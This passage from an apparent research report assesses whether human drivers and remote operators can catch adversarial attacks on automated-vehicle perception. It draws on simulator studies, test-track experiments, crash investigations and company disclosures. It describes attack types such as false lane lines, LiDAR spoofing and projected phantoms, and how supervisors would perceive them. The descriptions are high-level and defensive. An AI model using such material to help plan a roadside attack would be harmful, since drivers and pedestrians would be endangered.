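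A manufacturer also cannot assume that a driver who reacted well once will always do so. About 61% of the variation in the safety margin came from differences between the same person's responses, and 35% came from differences between people.

A driver who has taken over may not yet have the car under control. In the Leeds experiment, drivers reached their largest steering correction an average of 0.64 seconds after pulling the paddle. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that hands on the wheel and eyes on the road are only weak signs of a safe takeover. An attack study that stops timing when the driver touches the wheel will therefore overestimate the driver's chances of regaining control in time.

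### Why a warning changes the result

Much of the research on takeover times concerns planned takeovers, in which the car detects that it is reaching a limit and signals the driver to take control. Researchers measure takeover time from this warning. Once warned, drivers can start looking for the problem and preparing to steer or brake, and a good system warns them early enough to do so.

In a silent failure, the driver has to notice the need to intervene without being warned. A response time measured from a warning leaves out this step, so it can't be used on its own as the left-hand side of the rescue condition for an attack. A symbol that appears only on a screen is hardly better than no warning if the driver is looking elsewhere.

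The meta-analysis found that extra mental tasks generally slowed planned takeovers, but tasks that only involved listening made little difference. In the Leeds experiment, however, a listening task delayed responses to silent failures. The difference may be because a loud warning interrupts the driver's thoughts, while a gradual drift does not. The two results come from different kinds of test, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

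*Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, by Witt, Raisch and colleagues at BMW, compared failures with and without a warning. The researchers asked 20 people to use a hands-free Level 2 system on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona, at about 65 to 70 mph. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat secretly made the car drift towards the shoulder twice, first with an urgent warning and later without one.

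The 18 drivers with usable recordings put their hands on the wheel and began steering between 0.42 and 1.44 seconds after the drift began. They were significantly slower without the warning. The test may understate the value of a warning, because every driver experienced the drift with the warning first, which should have made the drift without it less surprising.

All the drivers steered back by themselves, although the safety driver sometimes helped steady the car afterwards. Eight of the 18 later said the system, not the driver, was responsible for driving, but they too had reacted quickly. These reactions support Tesla's argument that a driver can override a steering error. However, the safety driver triggered drifts only when the participant was attentive and the shoulder was clear, and several cars still crossed the lane line with one wheel. If there had been a barrier or another car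 beside the line, the same reaction might have been too late, though drivers might also have reacted sooner, as they did in a follow-up study in which a collision seemed imminent.

### A simulated driver against simulated attacks

None of these experiments included an attack on perception. Chen and colleagues combined such an attack with a driver and other safeguards in a closed-loop simulation. They connected OpenPilot to the driving simulator MetaDrive and ran six scenarios, including one in which another car cut in and one in which the car ahead suddenly stopped. The OpenPilot car began at 50 mph and caught up with slower traffic.

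The researchers put the kinds of errors that earlier patches had caused directly into OpenPilot's perception output, instead of showing the camera a patch. A distance attack made the vehicle ahead seem 10 to 38 metres farther away. A steering attack bent the car's intended path, and a mixed attack did both. The researchers ran each type of attack 120 times for every combination of safeguards. Without safeguards, every attack ended in a collision or a lane departure.

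The simulated driver followed fixed rules. It braked hard 2.5 seconds after a trigger such as a collision warning, unexpected acceleration, a car cutting in or a following distance of less than one vehicle length. It steered back 2.5 seconds after a lane departure warning, or after the car came within half a metre of a lane line. Some runs also included automatic emergency braking or OpenPilot's firmware checks, which block commands to accelerate or brake beyond set limits.

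| Safeguards | Accidents prevented, distance attack | Accidents prevented, steering attack | Accidents prevented, mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Emergency braking with compromised data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with an independent sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver and firmware checks | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, firmware checks and compromised braking | 51% | 47% | 50% |
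| Driver, firmware checks and independent braking | 100% | 53% | 52% |

The clearest result is that emergency braking prevented accidents in only 19% of the distance attacks when it used the same false distance as OpenPilot, but in all of them when it had the correct distance. A driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds prevented accidents in 40%, far fewer than a brake that has the correct distance and responds almost at once. The driver's figure is uncertain because the paper also reports accidents in 52% of those runs, and the two figures should add up to 100%.

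Emergency braking can't steer the car, but it prevented about 40% of the accidents in the steering attacks. The car was accelerating towards slower traffic, so the brakes sometimes stopped it before it left its lane. On an empty road, there would be nothing to brake for, so emergency braking would not prevent these accidents.

A driver who waits 2.5 seconds could prevent 48% of the accidents in the steering attacks, but could not have stopped the 0.95-second drift in the earlier example. Many of the simulated drifts must therefore have been slower. The driver also braked in 30% of these runs, which could have prevented some accidents without any steering. For both reasons, the result is weak evidence about fast attacks such as the dirty road patch.

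Chen and colleagues then varied the reaction time, leaving the driver as the only safeguard:

| Reaction time | Distance attack | Steering attack | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53% | 78% | 71% |
| 1.5 s | 55% | 56% | 70% |
| 2.0 s | 55% | 58% | 68% |
| 2.5 s | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| 3.0 s | 43% | 53% | 61% |
| 3.5 s | 42% | 40% | 53% |

A quick reaction helped most in the steering attacks, where the success rate fell from 78% at one second to 40% at 3.5 seconds. The small reversals are probably due to chance. With 120 runs, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and repeated runs of the same scenario may make the true margin larger. The range of reaction times came partly from University of Idaho teaching material, which gives less than one second for an alert driver and up to 3.5 seconds for others.

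In the mixed attacks, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver, firmware checks and emergency braking together prevented only 50% to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to emergency braking overriding the driver, which could prevent the driver from steering back into the lane.

That conflict may explain part of the drop, but not all of it. The rate was only 38% with the driver and the firmware checks but no emergency braking. Adding emergency braking improved the result, so the checks may have caused much of the drop. The researchers did not test the driver with emergency braking but without the checks, which would have separated the two effects.

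The simulation has other limits. OpenPilot crashed in 12 of 120 runs without any attack, 10 of them when the vehicle ahead suddenly stopped, so the attacks did not cause every accident. Most runs had a dry road. When the researchers reduced the road's grip by 75%, roughly to that of ice, the driver, the firmware checks and emergency braking with compromised data together prevented only 18% of accidents in the steering attacks, down from 47%.

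The most important limit is that the simulated driver always responds once a trigger occurs. Varying the reaction time from 1 to 3.5 seconds measures the effect of delay, but it leaves out drivers who are looking away or who see the drift and assume the car will correct it. If a third of drivers never responded and the rest reacted as simulated, the drivers' success rate in the steering attacks would fall from 48% to about 32%.

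## How reliance, warnings and training change supervision

As automation becomes more reliable, drivers become more likely to look away from the road, or to see a problem and leave the car to deal with it.

### Why rare errors weaken checking

Looking up to check the road is worth the effort when:

*chance of an error × harm the check would prevent > cost of the check*

Complacency can be fairly reasonable for the owner of an automated car, because as automation improves, errors become less likely but watching the road takes as much effort as before. Suppose a car makes one dangerous error every 50,000 km and its owner drives 15,000 km a year. The owner will meet an error about once every 3.3 years. If the owner looks at a phone a tenth of the time, an error will coincide with a lapse only about once every 33 years. Many people would accept that risk for themselves, although the other road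 users who share it have no say.

This reasoning assumes that errors occur at random, but an attacker chooses where they occur. Where someone has prepared a working attack, the chance of an error may be close to 100%, however reliable the car has been elsewhere. The attacker can also pick a road where drivers tend to relax. If drivers look at their phones half the time on a straight, familiar road but only a tenth of the time overall, an attack there is five times as likely as a random error to happen while the driver is looking away. The attacker can also choose a spot with oncoming traffic and no shoulder, where a late correction is useless.

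Attacks are probably so rare that they hardly change how much checking is worthwhile for an average driver. But a level of attention that suits random errors may fail badly at a place an attacker has chosen.

### Drivers who watched and still crashed

Drivers supervising an automated car may crash even when they are looking at the road. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of them, 76 people supervised a highly reliable car for 30 minutes and then met an obstacle that the car did not react to. Twenty-one (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it, even though they had received instructions about the system's limits and reminders whenever they looked away too much.

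Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the same 76 drives in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. The car, a Volvo XC90, seemed to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat secretly controlled it. It followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The obstacle, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car, first came into view about 11 seconds ahead. The car in front then hid it again, and swerved out of the lane when the obstacle was about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. For the driver, this was much like a hiding attack. At that speed, stopping takes about 35 metres of hard braking, so a driver who relied on the brakes had about 1.3 seconds to press them. Most of those who avoided the obstacle steered around it.

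After the drive, participants rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. Of the 46 with high trust, 21 crashed, and none of the 26 with low trust did. Both groups first showed surprise at about the same time, roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, but the low-trust drivers typically began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching it and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before. About half of those who crashed never steered, and none braked. Nearly all the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them it might not.

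The crash may have influenced those answers, since someone who has just hit an obstacle has a reason to say they trusted the car. Sorting the drivers by trust therefore depends on memory, although the steering times don't. Most of the drivers who crashed had also looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half hour, so they may have been following the drive less closely even though they were looking at the obstacle at the end.

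Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made little difference to how many crashed. Thirty drivers had to hold it and were reminded after five seconds with their hands off. Nine of them crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 drivers without the rule (26%). With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit. It also tested only an obstacle straight ahead. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that holding the wheel could help when the car steers wrongly, because the driver may resist by reflex. They cite an earlier experiment on lane drift in which drivers who ignored reminders to look at the road had to put their hands on the wheel, and more of them intervened successfully. A hands-on rule may therefore help more against a false lane line than against a hidden obstacle.

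In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers also made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, when using a hands-off Level 2 system than when driving manually. When driving manually, most had acted before the hazard fully developed.

### Sharing the steering

One possible remedy is to keep the driver steering. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared two ways of dividing control during silent perception failures. Twenty-four people at Delft University of Technology used virtual-reality headsets to supervise a simulated car that repeatedly overtook slower traffic at 50 km/h. In each of eight automated drives, the car failed to detect one motorcyclist and steered into that rider's path. Participants could steer but not brake.

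In half of these drives, the driver and the automation steered together, and each could sense the other's force on the wheel. In the other half, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take over. When drivers shared the steering, they reacted about 1.3 standard deviations sooner and stayed somewhat further from a collision. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from measurement, because the researchers identified reactions differently in the two modes. The difference in distance from a collision was smaller but doesn't have this problem.

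Drivers who reacted more slowly tended to report more control over the car, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. A driver's feeling of control is therefore poor evidence that they would catch an error in time.

The experiment can't show how complacency develops, because the car failed in every automated drive and the researchers had warned participants that it might. The drivers were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary.

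The design of systems already on sale seems to matter in a similar way. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Drivers used to Level 2 systems that switch off when they steer were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations than drivers whose systems allow some manual steering.

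### What drivers do on real roads

Outside the laboratory, drivers quickly learn how little attention a system requires. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports two monthlong studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. Autopilot, which at the time measured attention only by the force on the steering wheel, issued 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles.

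Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel before a reminder escalated. They also looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each reminder. Anyone who counted only the escalated warnings would therefore think supervision had improved.

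The other study followed 29 people in a Volvo with a Level 2 system called Pilot Assist. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. One group did so more than 30% of the time. Both samples are small, and one Tesla driver accounted for 12 of the 16 Autopilot lockouts, so the rates may not apply to drivers in general. The change over time is better evidence, because the researchers compared the same people in different weeks.

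Crash investigations show what can happen when the car misses an obstacle and the driver isn't watching. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two nighttime crashes in which a Ford using the hands-free system BlueCruise hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph. Neither the driver nor the system braked or steered in either case. The crashes killed three people. In each, the driver ahead had swerved around the stationary car moments earlier, much as the lead car did on the Swedish test track.

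The NTSB found that both Ford drivers had adequate opportunity to see and avoid the danger. It blamed distraction and overreliance on the automation, and in one case also alcohol and speeding. Neither case involved an attacker, but a hiding attack would put the driver in the same position.

Bad visibility can also cause silent failures. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, has investigated Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that can also change lanes and obey traffic signals. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later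 update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026, and in July it asked Tesla for more evidence on whether drivers get enough time to respond (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) described further deaths in federal records, parts of which are redacted, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. A system that was on during a crash didn't necessarily cause it. These counts also don't give a rate, because they don't include the distance driven or the errors that drivers corrected.

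Drivers do correct some errors. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes users of an earlier FSD version. One grabbed the wheel when the car nearly drove into a building. Another, waiting at a railway crossing, braked when the passing train, which the car had displayed as a line of lorries, vanished from the screen and the car began to accelerate. A third had not seen an object in the road until a passenger pointed it out. These accounts show that a watchful driver can catch an obstacle the car misses, but people who failed to catch one are less likely to appear in such interviews.

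### What driver monitoring can detect

Driver monitoring systems estimate attention from measurable signs. A sensor in the steering column detects force on the wheel, and a cabin camera detects where the driver's head and eyes point.

Each measurement can be wrong. About half of the Autopilot warnings in the IIHS study came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. A camera-based system can fail to warn a driver who is distracted. Ford's system restarted its distraction timer after even a brief glance at the road, so a driver could look away repeatedly without a warning. It also couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of the road. NTSB has asked Ford to fix both problems. The lawmaker in the Claims Journal report asked whether regulators had tested Tesla's safeguards with the camera obstructed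 or the driver in sunglasses or a hat.

Better sensors could fix most of these problems, but not the one on the Swedish test track. All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road during the last two seconds before the obstacle, and 21 of them still crashed. Even a perfect gaze camera would have flagged almost none of them. No current sensor can measure whether a driver understands that the car isn't going to brake.

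UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, sets rules for Level 2 systems in countries that apply it, including those of the European Union but not the United States. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, using signs such as hands on the wheel and where the driver is looking. If the driver seems disengaged, the car must give increasingly urgent warnings and, if these fail, stop safely. Manufacturers must not describe a system in ways that lead customers to overestimate it.

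These rules should reduce long lapses such as sleep. They protect less against a fast attack, because the warnings respond to the driver's behaviour rather than to an error in the car's perception. Pipkorn and colleagues describe an older European rule that let a driver keep both hands off the wheel for 15 seconds before a visual warning and 30 seconds before an audible one. The dirty road patch took a simulated car to the edge of its lane in about one second. Even a much stricter timer would be too slow unless it had got the driver to look up before the attack began.

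The United States has no equivalent performance standard for driver monitoring, and NTSB called the need for one urgent.

### Experiments with simulated cyberattacks

Several teams have exposed drivers to cyberattacks to test whether warnings or training help. Most of these experiments imitated hacked controls or displays instead of adversarial patterns on the road, so they are indirect evidence about physical attacks. They are better evidence of how people react when a car behaves strangely.

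*Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) compared a silent failure with an obvious one. The 38 participants did a word-search puzzle while a simulated Level 3 car drove along a motorway. In one drive, the turn signals failed without any notice as the car overtook. In another, the screen showed a message claiming that the participant's personal data had been encrypted and demanding £200. Neither failure affected the car's driving, and nobody asked the participants to take over.

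Six drivers took over after the silent failure and nine after the ransom message, too small a difference to rule out chance. No one took over in a drive without a failure. Fewer people returned to their word search after the message (24) than after the silent failure (32). One driver took over after seeing the message and crashed about four seconds after it appeared. The car had been driving normally, so an alarming message that didn't explain what to do may have made that driver less safe.

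In *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?*, Parker, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts divided 32 people aged 18 to 26 into four groups, which received training, warnings, both or neither. The training took about 10 minutes. Participants then drove a simulated car themselves and encountered false sirens, false dashboard lights and finally a car that weaved between lanes by itself. Warnings appeared about five seconds after each attack began.

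Drivers looked at the warnings but did not reliably change what they did. Training alone clearly raised the odds that a driver would pull over, to about 6.6 times the odds with neither measure. Training and warnings together raised the odds to about 50 times that baseline, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 6 to 470.

The comparison slightly favours training over warnings, because only the warning for the weaving car told drivers to slow down and prepare to pull over. The others mentioned only discomfort and distraction. Trained drivers also pulled over for every attack, including sirens that posed no direct danger. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Driving Style on Responses to Unexpected Vehicle Cyberattacks*, apparently analysed the same 32 drivers. They found that trained drivers slowed more and reacted about nine seconds sooner on average. But for the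 weaving car they counted only pulling over as a reaction, so the nine-second difference does not show how much sooner trained drivers began correcting the steering.

*Evaluating factors that impact situation awareness and takeover responses during cyberattacks*, a Level 2 simulator study by Aliebrahimi in Colorado, came closer to the situation of a supervising driver. Twenty people took four drives, two with attacks on the vehicle and two with attacks on road infrastructure. Most participants noticed the attacks, but only about half took over, and in one attack nobody did. They were more likely to intervene when the danger was familiar, such as a car failing to stop at a stop sign. People who knew more about cybersecurity were more aware of what was happening, but other differences between them and the rest may explain this.

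The largest of these experiments took place on a real road. In *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response* (2025), 50 people drove a medium-heavy truck until an attack disrupted its instrument display. One group knew nothing about attacks, another knew that one might happen, and a third also had a simple procedure to follow.

| Group | Average reaction time |
|---|---|
| No information | 30.29 s |
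| Told an attack was possible | 16.12 s |
| Told, and given a procedure | 7.53 s |

Everyone who was given the procedure stopped. Ordinary drivers in this group stopped within 224 metres on average, compared with 828 metres for those given no information. Knowing what to do helped considerably more than knowing only about the threat.

Even the shortest average reaction time is several times longer than a false lane line or a hidden obstacle may allow. Drivers would probably react faster to an attack on steering, because a car steering off the road is more urgent than a faulty display. But this evidence supports training mainly for what happens after the first few seconds, when a driver has to decide whether to stop, switch off the automation or carry on.

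Training may also improve what drivers look at. In a simulator study, Petkac (2026), in *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, found that trained drivers looked more often at information relevant to an attack and controlled the car more steadily than drivers given a placebo programme. The placebo makes it less likely that the extra attention participants received explains the difference. The Massachusetts drivers had finished their training shortly before the attacks, but an owner might need to remember it for years without ever using it.

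### Why most attack warnings would be false

If training works best when drivers know an attack is under way, a car that detects attacks could warn them. The difficulty is that real attacks are rare, and even a good technical detector sometimes raises a false alarm. The share of warnings worth believing is:

*share that are real = real warnings / (real warnings + false alarms)*

Suppose attacks occur once per 10 million kilometres, and a detector catches every one but gives a false alarm every 1,000 kilometres. Over 10 million kilometres, it gives one real warning and 10,000 false ones, so only about one warning in 10,000 is real. Nobody knows the true attack rate, but almost all warnings will be false if attacks are far rarer than false alarms.

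| False alarm rate | False alarms per real attack | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 km | 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| One per 100,000 km | 100 | About 1 in 100 |
| One per 10 million km | 1 | 1 in 2 |

Someone who drives 15,000 km a year would get 15 false alarms a year at the highest rate and encounter a real attack about once in 670 years. After a year or two, the driver would reasonably conclude that the warning means nothing. Drivers stop checking reliable automation by the same reasoning, and in both cases it fails when an attacker has prepared the road ahead.

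Drivers don't always resent frequent warnings. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, most drivers who had received attention reminders said they were helpful. But a driver can usually tell whether a reminder to watch the road is justified. With an attack warning, the driver may see nothing unusual whether or not there is an attack, and can't tell a false alarm from an attack that did no harm.

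The right response to a warning also depends on how often it is false. If drivers pulled over for five minutes at each warning, they would spend more than 800 hours stopped for every real attack, compared with under six hours if they only looked up for two seconds. Stopping beside a fast road is also dangerous. A warning that is usually false can justify asking drivers to check the road, but the stopping procedure that worked so well on the truck needs a much more reliable warning.

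A manufacturer could make warnings more reliable by comparing them across many cars. At one false alarm per 1,000 kilometres, the chance of one on a given 100-metre stretch is 1 in 10,000. If false alarms were independent, two cars in a row would both raise one there once in 100 million pairs, so repeated warnings at one place would be strong evidence that something on that road was misleading the cars. The cause might still be an odd-looking billboard rather than an attack, and the comparison would not help the first car to pass.

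## What remote operators can see and correct

Because a robotaxi has no driver, a remote operator is the only person who might correct its software if it accepts a false perception. The operator may be in another state or country.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what these operators do. Aurora runs driverless trucks, and the other six, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, develop self-driving passenger vehicles. Their replies and the resulting report from Markey's office, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, are the main public evidence. Both call for some caution, because the companies had reason to play down how much their vehicles depend on people and Markey's office wrote as a critic of the industry.

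### A session from request to decision

A session normally begins when the vehicle's software requests help. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example. A Motional vehicle typically stops first, then sends the operator a description of the situation and a proposed plan. Waymo's vehicles can request help even when their software has enough confidence to proceed, and they keep trying to resolve the situation while they wait. According to Waymo's reply, they resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent responds.

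A remote Waymo agent gets live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors detect, according to techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*. Zoox's operators can also see the vehicle's planned next action.

The operator's advice may be a single word or a whole route. Waymo, quoted in Gizmodo, says an agent can mark a lane as closed, ask the vehicle to use a particular lane or propose a path. May Mobility's agents approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes or suggest others.

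The vehicle decides whether to follow a remote operator's advice. Waymo describes a case in which a vehicle delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Motional's vehicles won't proceed if they detect an object in the planned path, whatever the operator suggests.

This rule protects people from bad advice, but the vehicle checks the advice against its own perception, which may be wrong. If LiDAR spoofing has stopped a vehicle in front of a wall that doesn't exist, the operator can see a clear road and suggest driving on, but the vehicle may refuse because it still detects the wall. If an attack has hidden a pedestrian instead, the vehicle has no basis for rejecting a path through the pedestrian. When Motional's operators can't resolve a problem remotely, the company may send someone to the vehicle.

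Tesla gives its operators more control. They can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it themselves. They can take over only if the car is going 2 mph or less and its software grants them access, and they can't exceed 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped vehicle off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February it had never used it outside training. These powers could free a car that has stopped for a phantom object, but they couldn't save a pedestrian from a car doing 30 mph, because Tesla operators can't take control at that speed.

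### Why a fooled vehicle may not ask

Accepting a false lane line or a fake speed limit does not itself trigger a vehicle's request for help, just as missing a pedestrian does not.

Remote operators are also unlikely to notice the mistake without being asked. Waymo's agents don't continuously watch any vehicle. They wait in a shared pool, answer a question, which usually takes seconds, and then return to the pool. Waymo says these requests aren't designed to help with real-time collision avoidance. Tesla's operators can't connect to a car whenever they like, and Zoox's get involved only on request.

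A remote agent may become involved only after a collision. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle travelling at 17 mph hit a 9-year-old who had crossed between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes the vehicle braking by itself and records no action by the agent until after the impact. The agent then called the emergency services and later directed the vehicle to the kerb. The child had minor injuries. No attack was involved, but an attack that hid a pedestrian from the vehicle could leave an agent just as little time to intervene.

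A vehicle that has stopped for a phantom obstacle is more likely to request help from a remote operator, but by then the sudden braking has either caused a crash or passed without one.

The companies don't present remote assistance as protection against false perceptions. Aurora, for example, requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody answers a request.

### Forty-three vehicles per agent

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That makes:

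*3,000 vehicles / 70 agents ≈ 43 vehicles per agent*

If every agent were helping a different vehicle, agents would be looking at the surroundings of only 2.3% of the fleet. The share would be higher among vehicles on the road, since some would be parked or charging, but agents also spend time waiting for requests. An agent would therefore rarely be looking during an attack that doesn't prompt a request.

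The ratio is a weaker guide to whether Waymo has enough agents for the requests it does get, because that depends on how often vehicles request help and how long each response takes. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their operators intervene. Waymo says that its vehicles request help less often per mile than they used to, so a fleet can grow faster than its staff without longer waits.

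The February ratio may already be out of date. That month, Waymo reported just over 400,000 rides a week across all its cities. By September, it was providing about 357,000 a week in California alone, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo operated in 13 metropolitan areas by then but did not disclose its exact fleet size. Without a newer count of agents, it isn't clear whether each one now supports more vehicles.

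### How far a vehicle travels before it gets an answer

Markey also asked about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and operator. The table shows how far a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) travels during each one-way delay.

| Company | One-way delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, typical | 100–140 ms | 1.5–2.1 m |
| Waymo, US centres, median | 150 ms | 2.3 m |
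| Nuro | 200 ms | 3 m |
| Waymo, Philippine centres, median | 250 ms | 3.8 m |
| Motional, vehicle to operator | 300 ms | 4.5 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 5 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 7.5 m |

Aurora and Tesla gave no latency figures. Motional's signals take only 80 milliseconds to travel from the operator to the vehicle, probably because an instruction contains far less data than the video sent the other way.

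The operator usually takes much longer to respond than the signal takes to travel. Waymo says the average time from request to advice, including both delays, is "a matter of seconds". If an exchange takes five seconds, a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second covers 75 metres before it gets an answer. Moving an agent from the Philippines to the United States would shorten the round trip by 0.2 seconds, in which the vehicle travels 3 metres.

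Markey's report treats the longer delay from the Philippines as a serious risk. The delay would be a serious risk for remote driving, and the report cites research suggesting that remote driving can become dangerous at 300 milliseconds. For remote assistance, the report acknowledges that neither research nor a federal standard has identified a dangerous delay. A stopped vehicle can usually wait another fifth of a second. The main risk is that the scene changes after the operator has looked at it, and the vehicle then has to detect the change and reject the advice.

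A five-second exchange is too slow for many attacks. In the earlier example of a broken-down lorry, a supervising driver had 2.1 seconds to start braking after the first sign that the car had failed to detect it. A remote agent would respond too late even if the vehicle requested help at that first sign.

### What each attack would look like on the screen

An operator who gets a request has to judge the scene through the vehicle's own sensors. The table shows what an operator with camera video and a 3D map would likely see. These are inferences from how the attacks work, since the attack studies did not include remote operators.

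| Attack | Camera video | 3D map | Would the vehicle ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered or fake sign | A readable sign, or a picture that looks like advertising | Probably nothing unusual | Unlikely, unless the sign conflicts with stored data |
| Road patch or false lane line | A stain, or bright strips | Perhaps a false lane | Unlikely |
| Projected pedestrian | A figure on the road | Flat road in the LiDAR data | Possibly, after stopping |
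| LiDAR spoofing that hides a pedestrian | The pedestrian | A gap or scattered points | Unlikely, unless software detects the noise |
| LiDAR spoofing that adds a wall | A clear road | A wall | Possibly, after stopping |
| Pattern that falsifies stereo distance | A real object with ordinary-looking stripes | The object in the wrong place | Possibly, if it appears too close |
| Pulsed light | A dark or washed-out picture | Normal LiDAR data | Possibly, if software detects a camera fault |

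LiDAR spoofing should be among the easiest attacks to recognise remotely, because it doesn't affect the video. The operator can see that the road is clear, or that someone is standing in it. But they still have to decide which display to trust, because always trusting the video would sometimes mean sending a vehicle towards a real obstacle that the camera had missed in the dark.

A projected figure creates the opposite conflict, in which the video shows a person and the LiDAR data shows a flat road. The figure may look more convincing on a screen than it would from the driver's seat, especially if the picture is compressed or the operator looks only briefly. If the phantom disappears before the operator connects, the operator will see nothing wrong in the live view. A recording could show what the vehicle reacted to, such as the stop sign that appeared for half a second in an advertisement,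 but only if the operator thinks to replay it.

A false distance is harder to judge. People can estimate distance in a flat picture from the familiar size of a car, but they may not notice an error of several metres. The 3D map doesn't help if it uses the same stereo calculation, because it shows the false distance as an ordinary measurement.

Pulsed light puts a remote operator at the greatest disadvantage compared with a driver in the car. The driver can look through the windscreen, but the operator may receive the same damaged image as the vehicle. Remote operators also miss the physical cues that warn a driver of a problem, such as a tug on the wheel or sudden braking.

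### An operator who gave the wrong answer

Even when a vehicle requests help, the operator may make things worse. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle with no one on board stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was loading students on the other side of the road. The bus had flashing red lights and two extended stop arms, and Texas law required traffic to stop.

According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an automated vehicle sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the agent replied.

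The vehicle had behaved correctly until it received the answer. Markey's report fairly uses the case to challenge the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A likely explanation is that the vehicle could easily check whether its lane was free, but that check wouldn't catch a wrong answer about a traffic rule, and the vehicle had requested help because its reading of the signals was uncertain.

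The report also raises the questions of whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether network delay caused the mistake. A missing US licence seems unlikely, because the Waymo agents with foreign licences work in the Philippines. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain the mistake or give the agent's response time.

One wrong answer can't establish an error rate, and the companies haven't released the session counts needed to calculate one. But the case is relevant to phantom obstacles, where "No" would be the right answer. Agents who often tell vehicles to ignore things that aren't there may become quicker to dismiss something real.

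Most of the school bus problem may be unrelated to remote agents. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a federal review, opened in November, of whether Waymo's software fix was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had completed the fix.

### When too many vehicles ask at once

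On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they can proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests created a backlog, and waiting vehicles added to the congestion.

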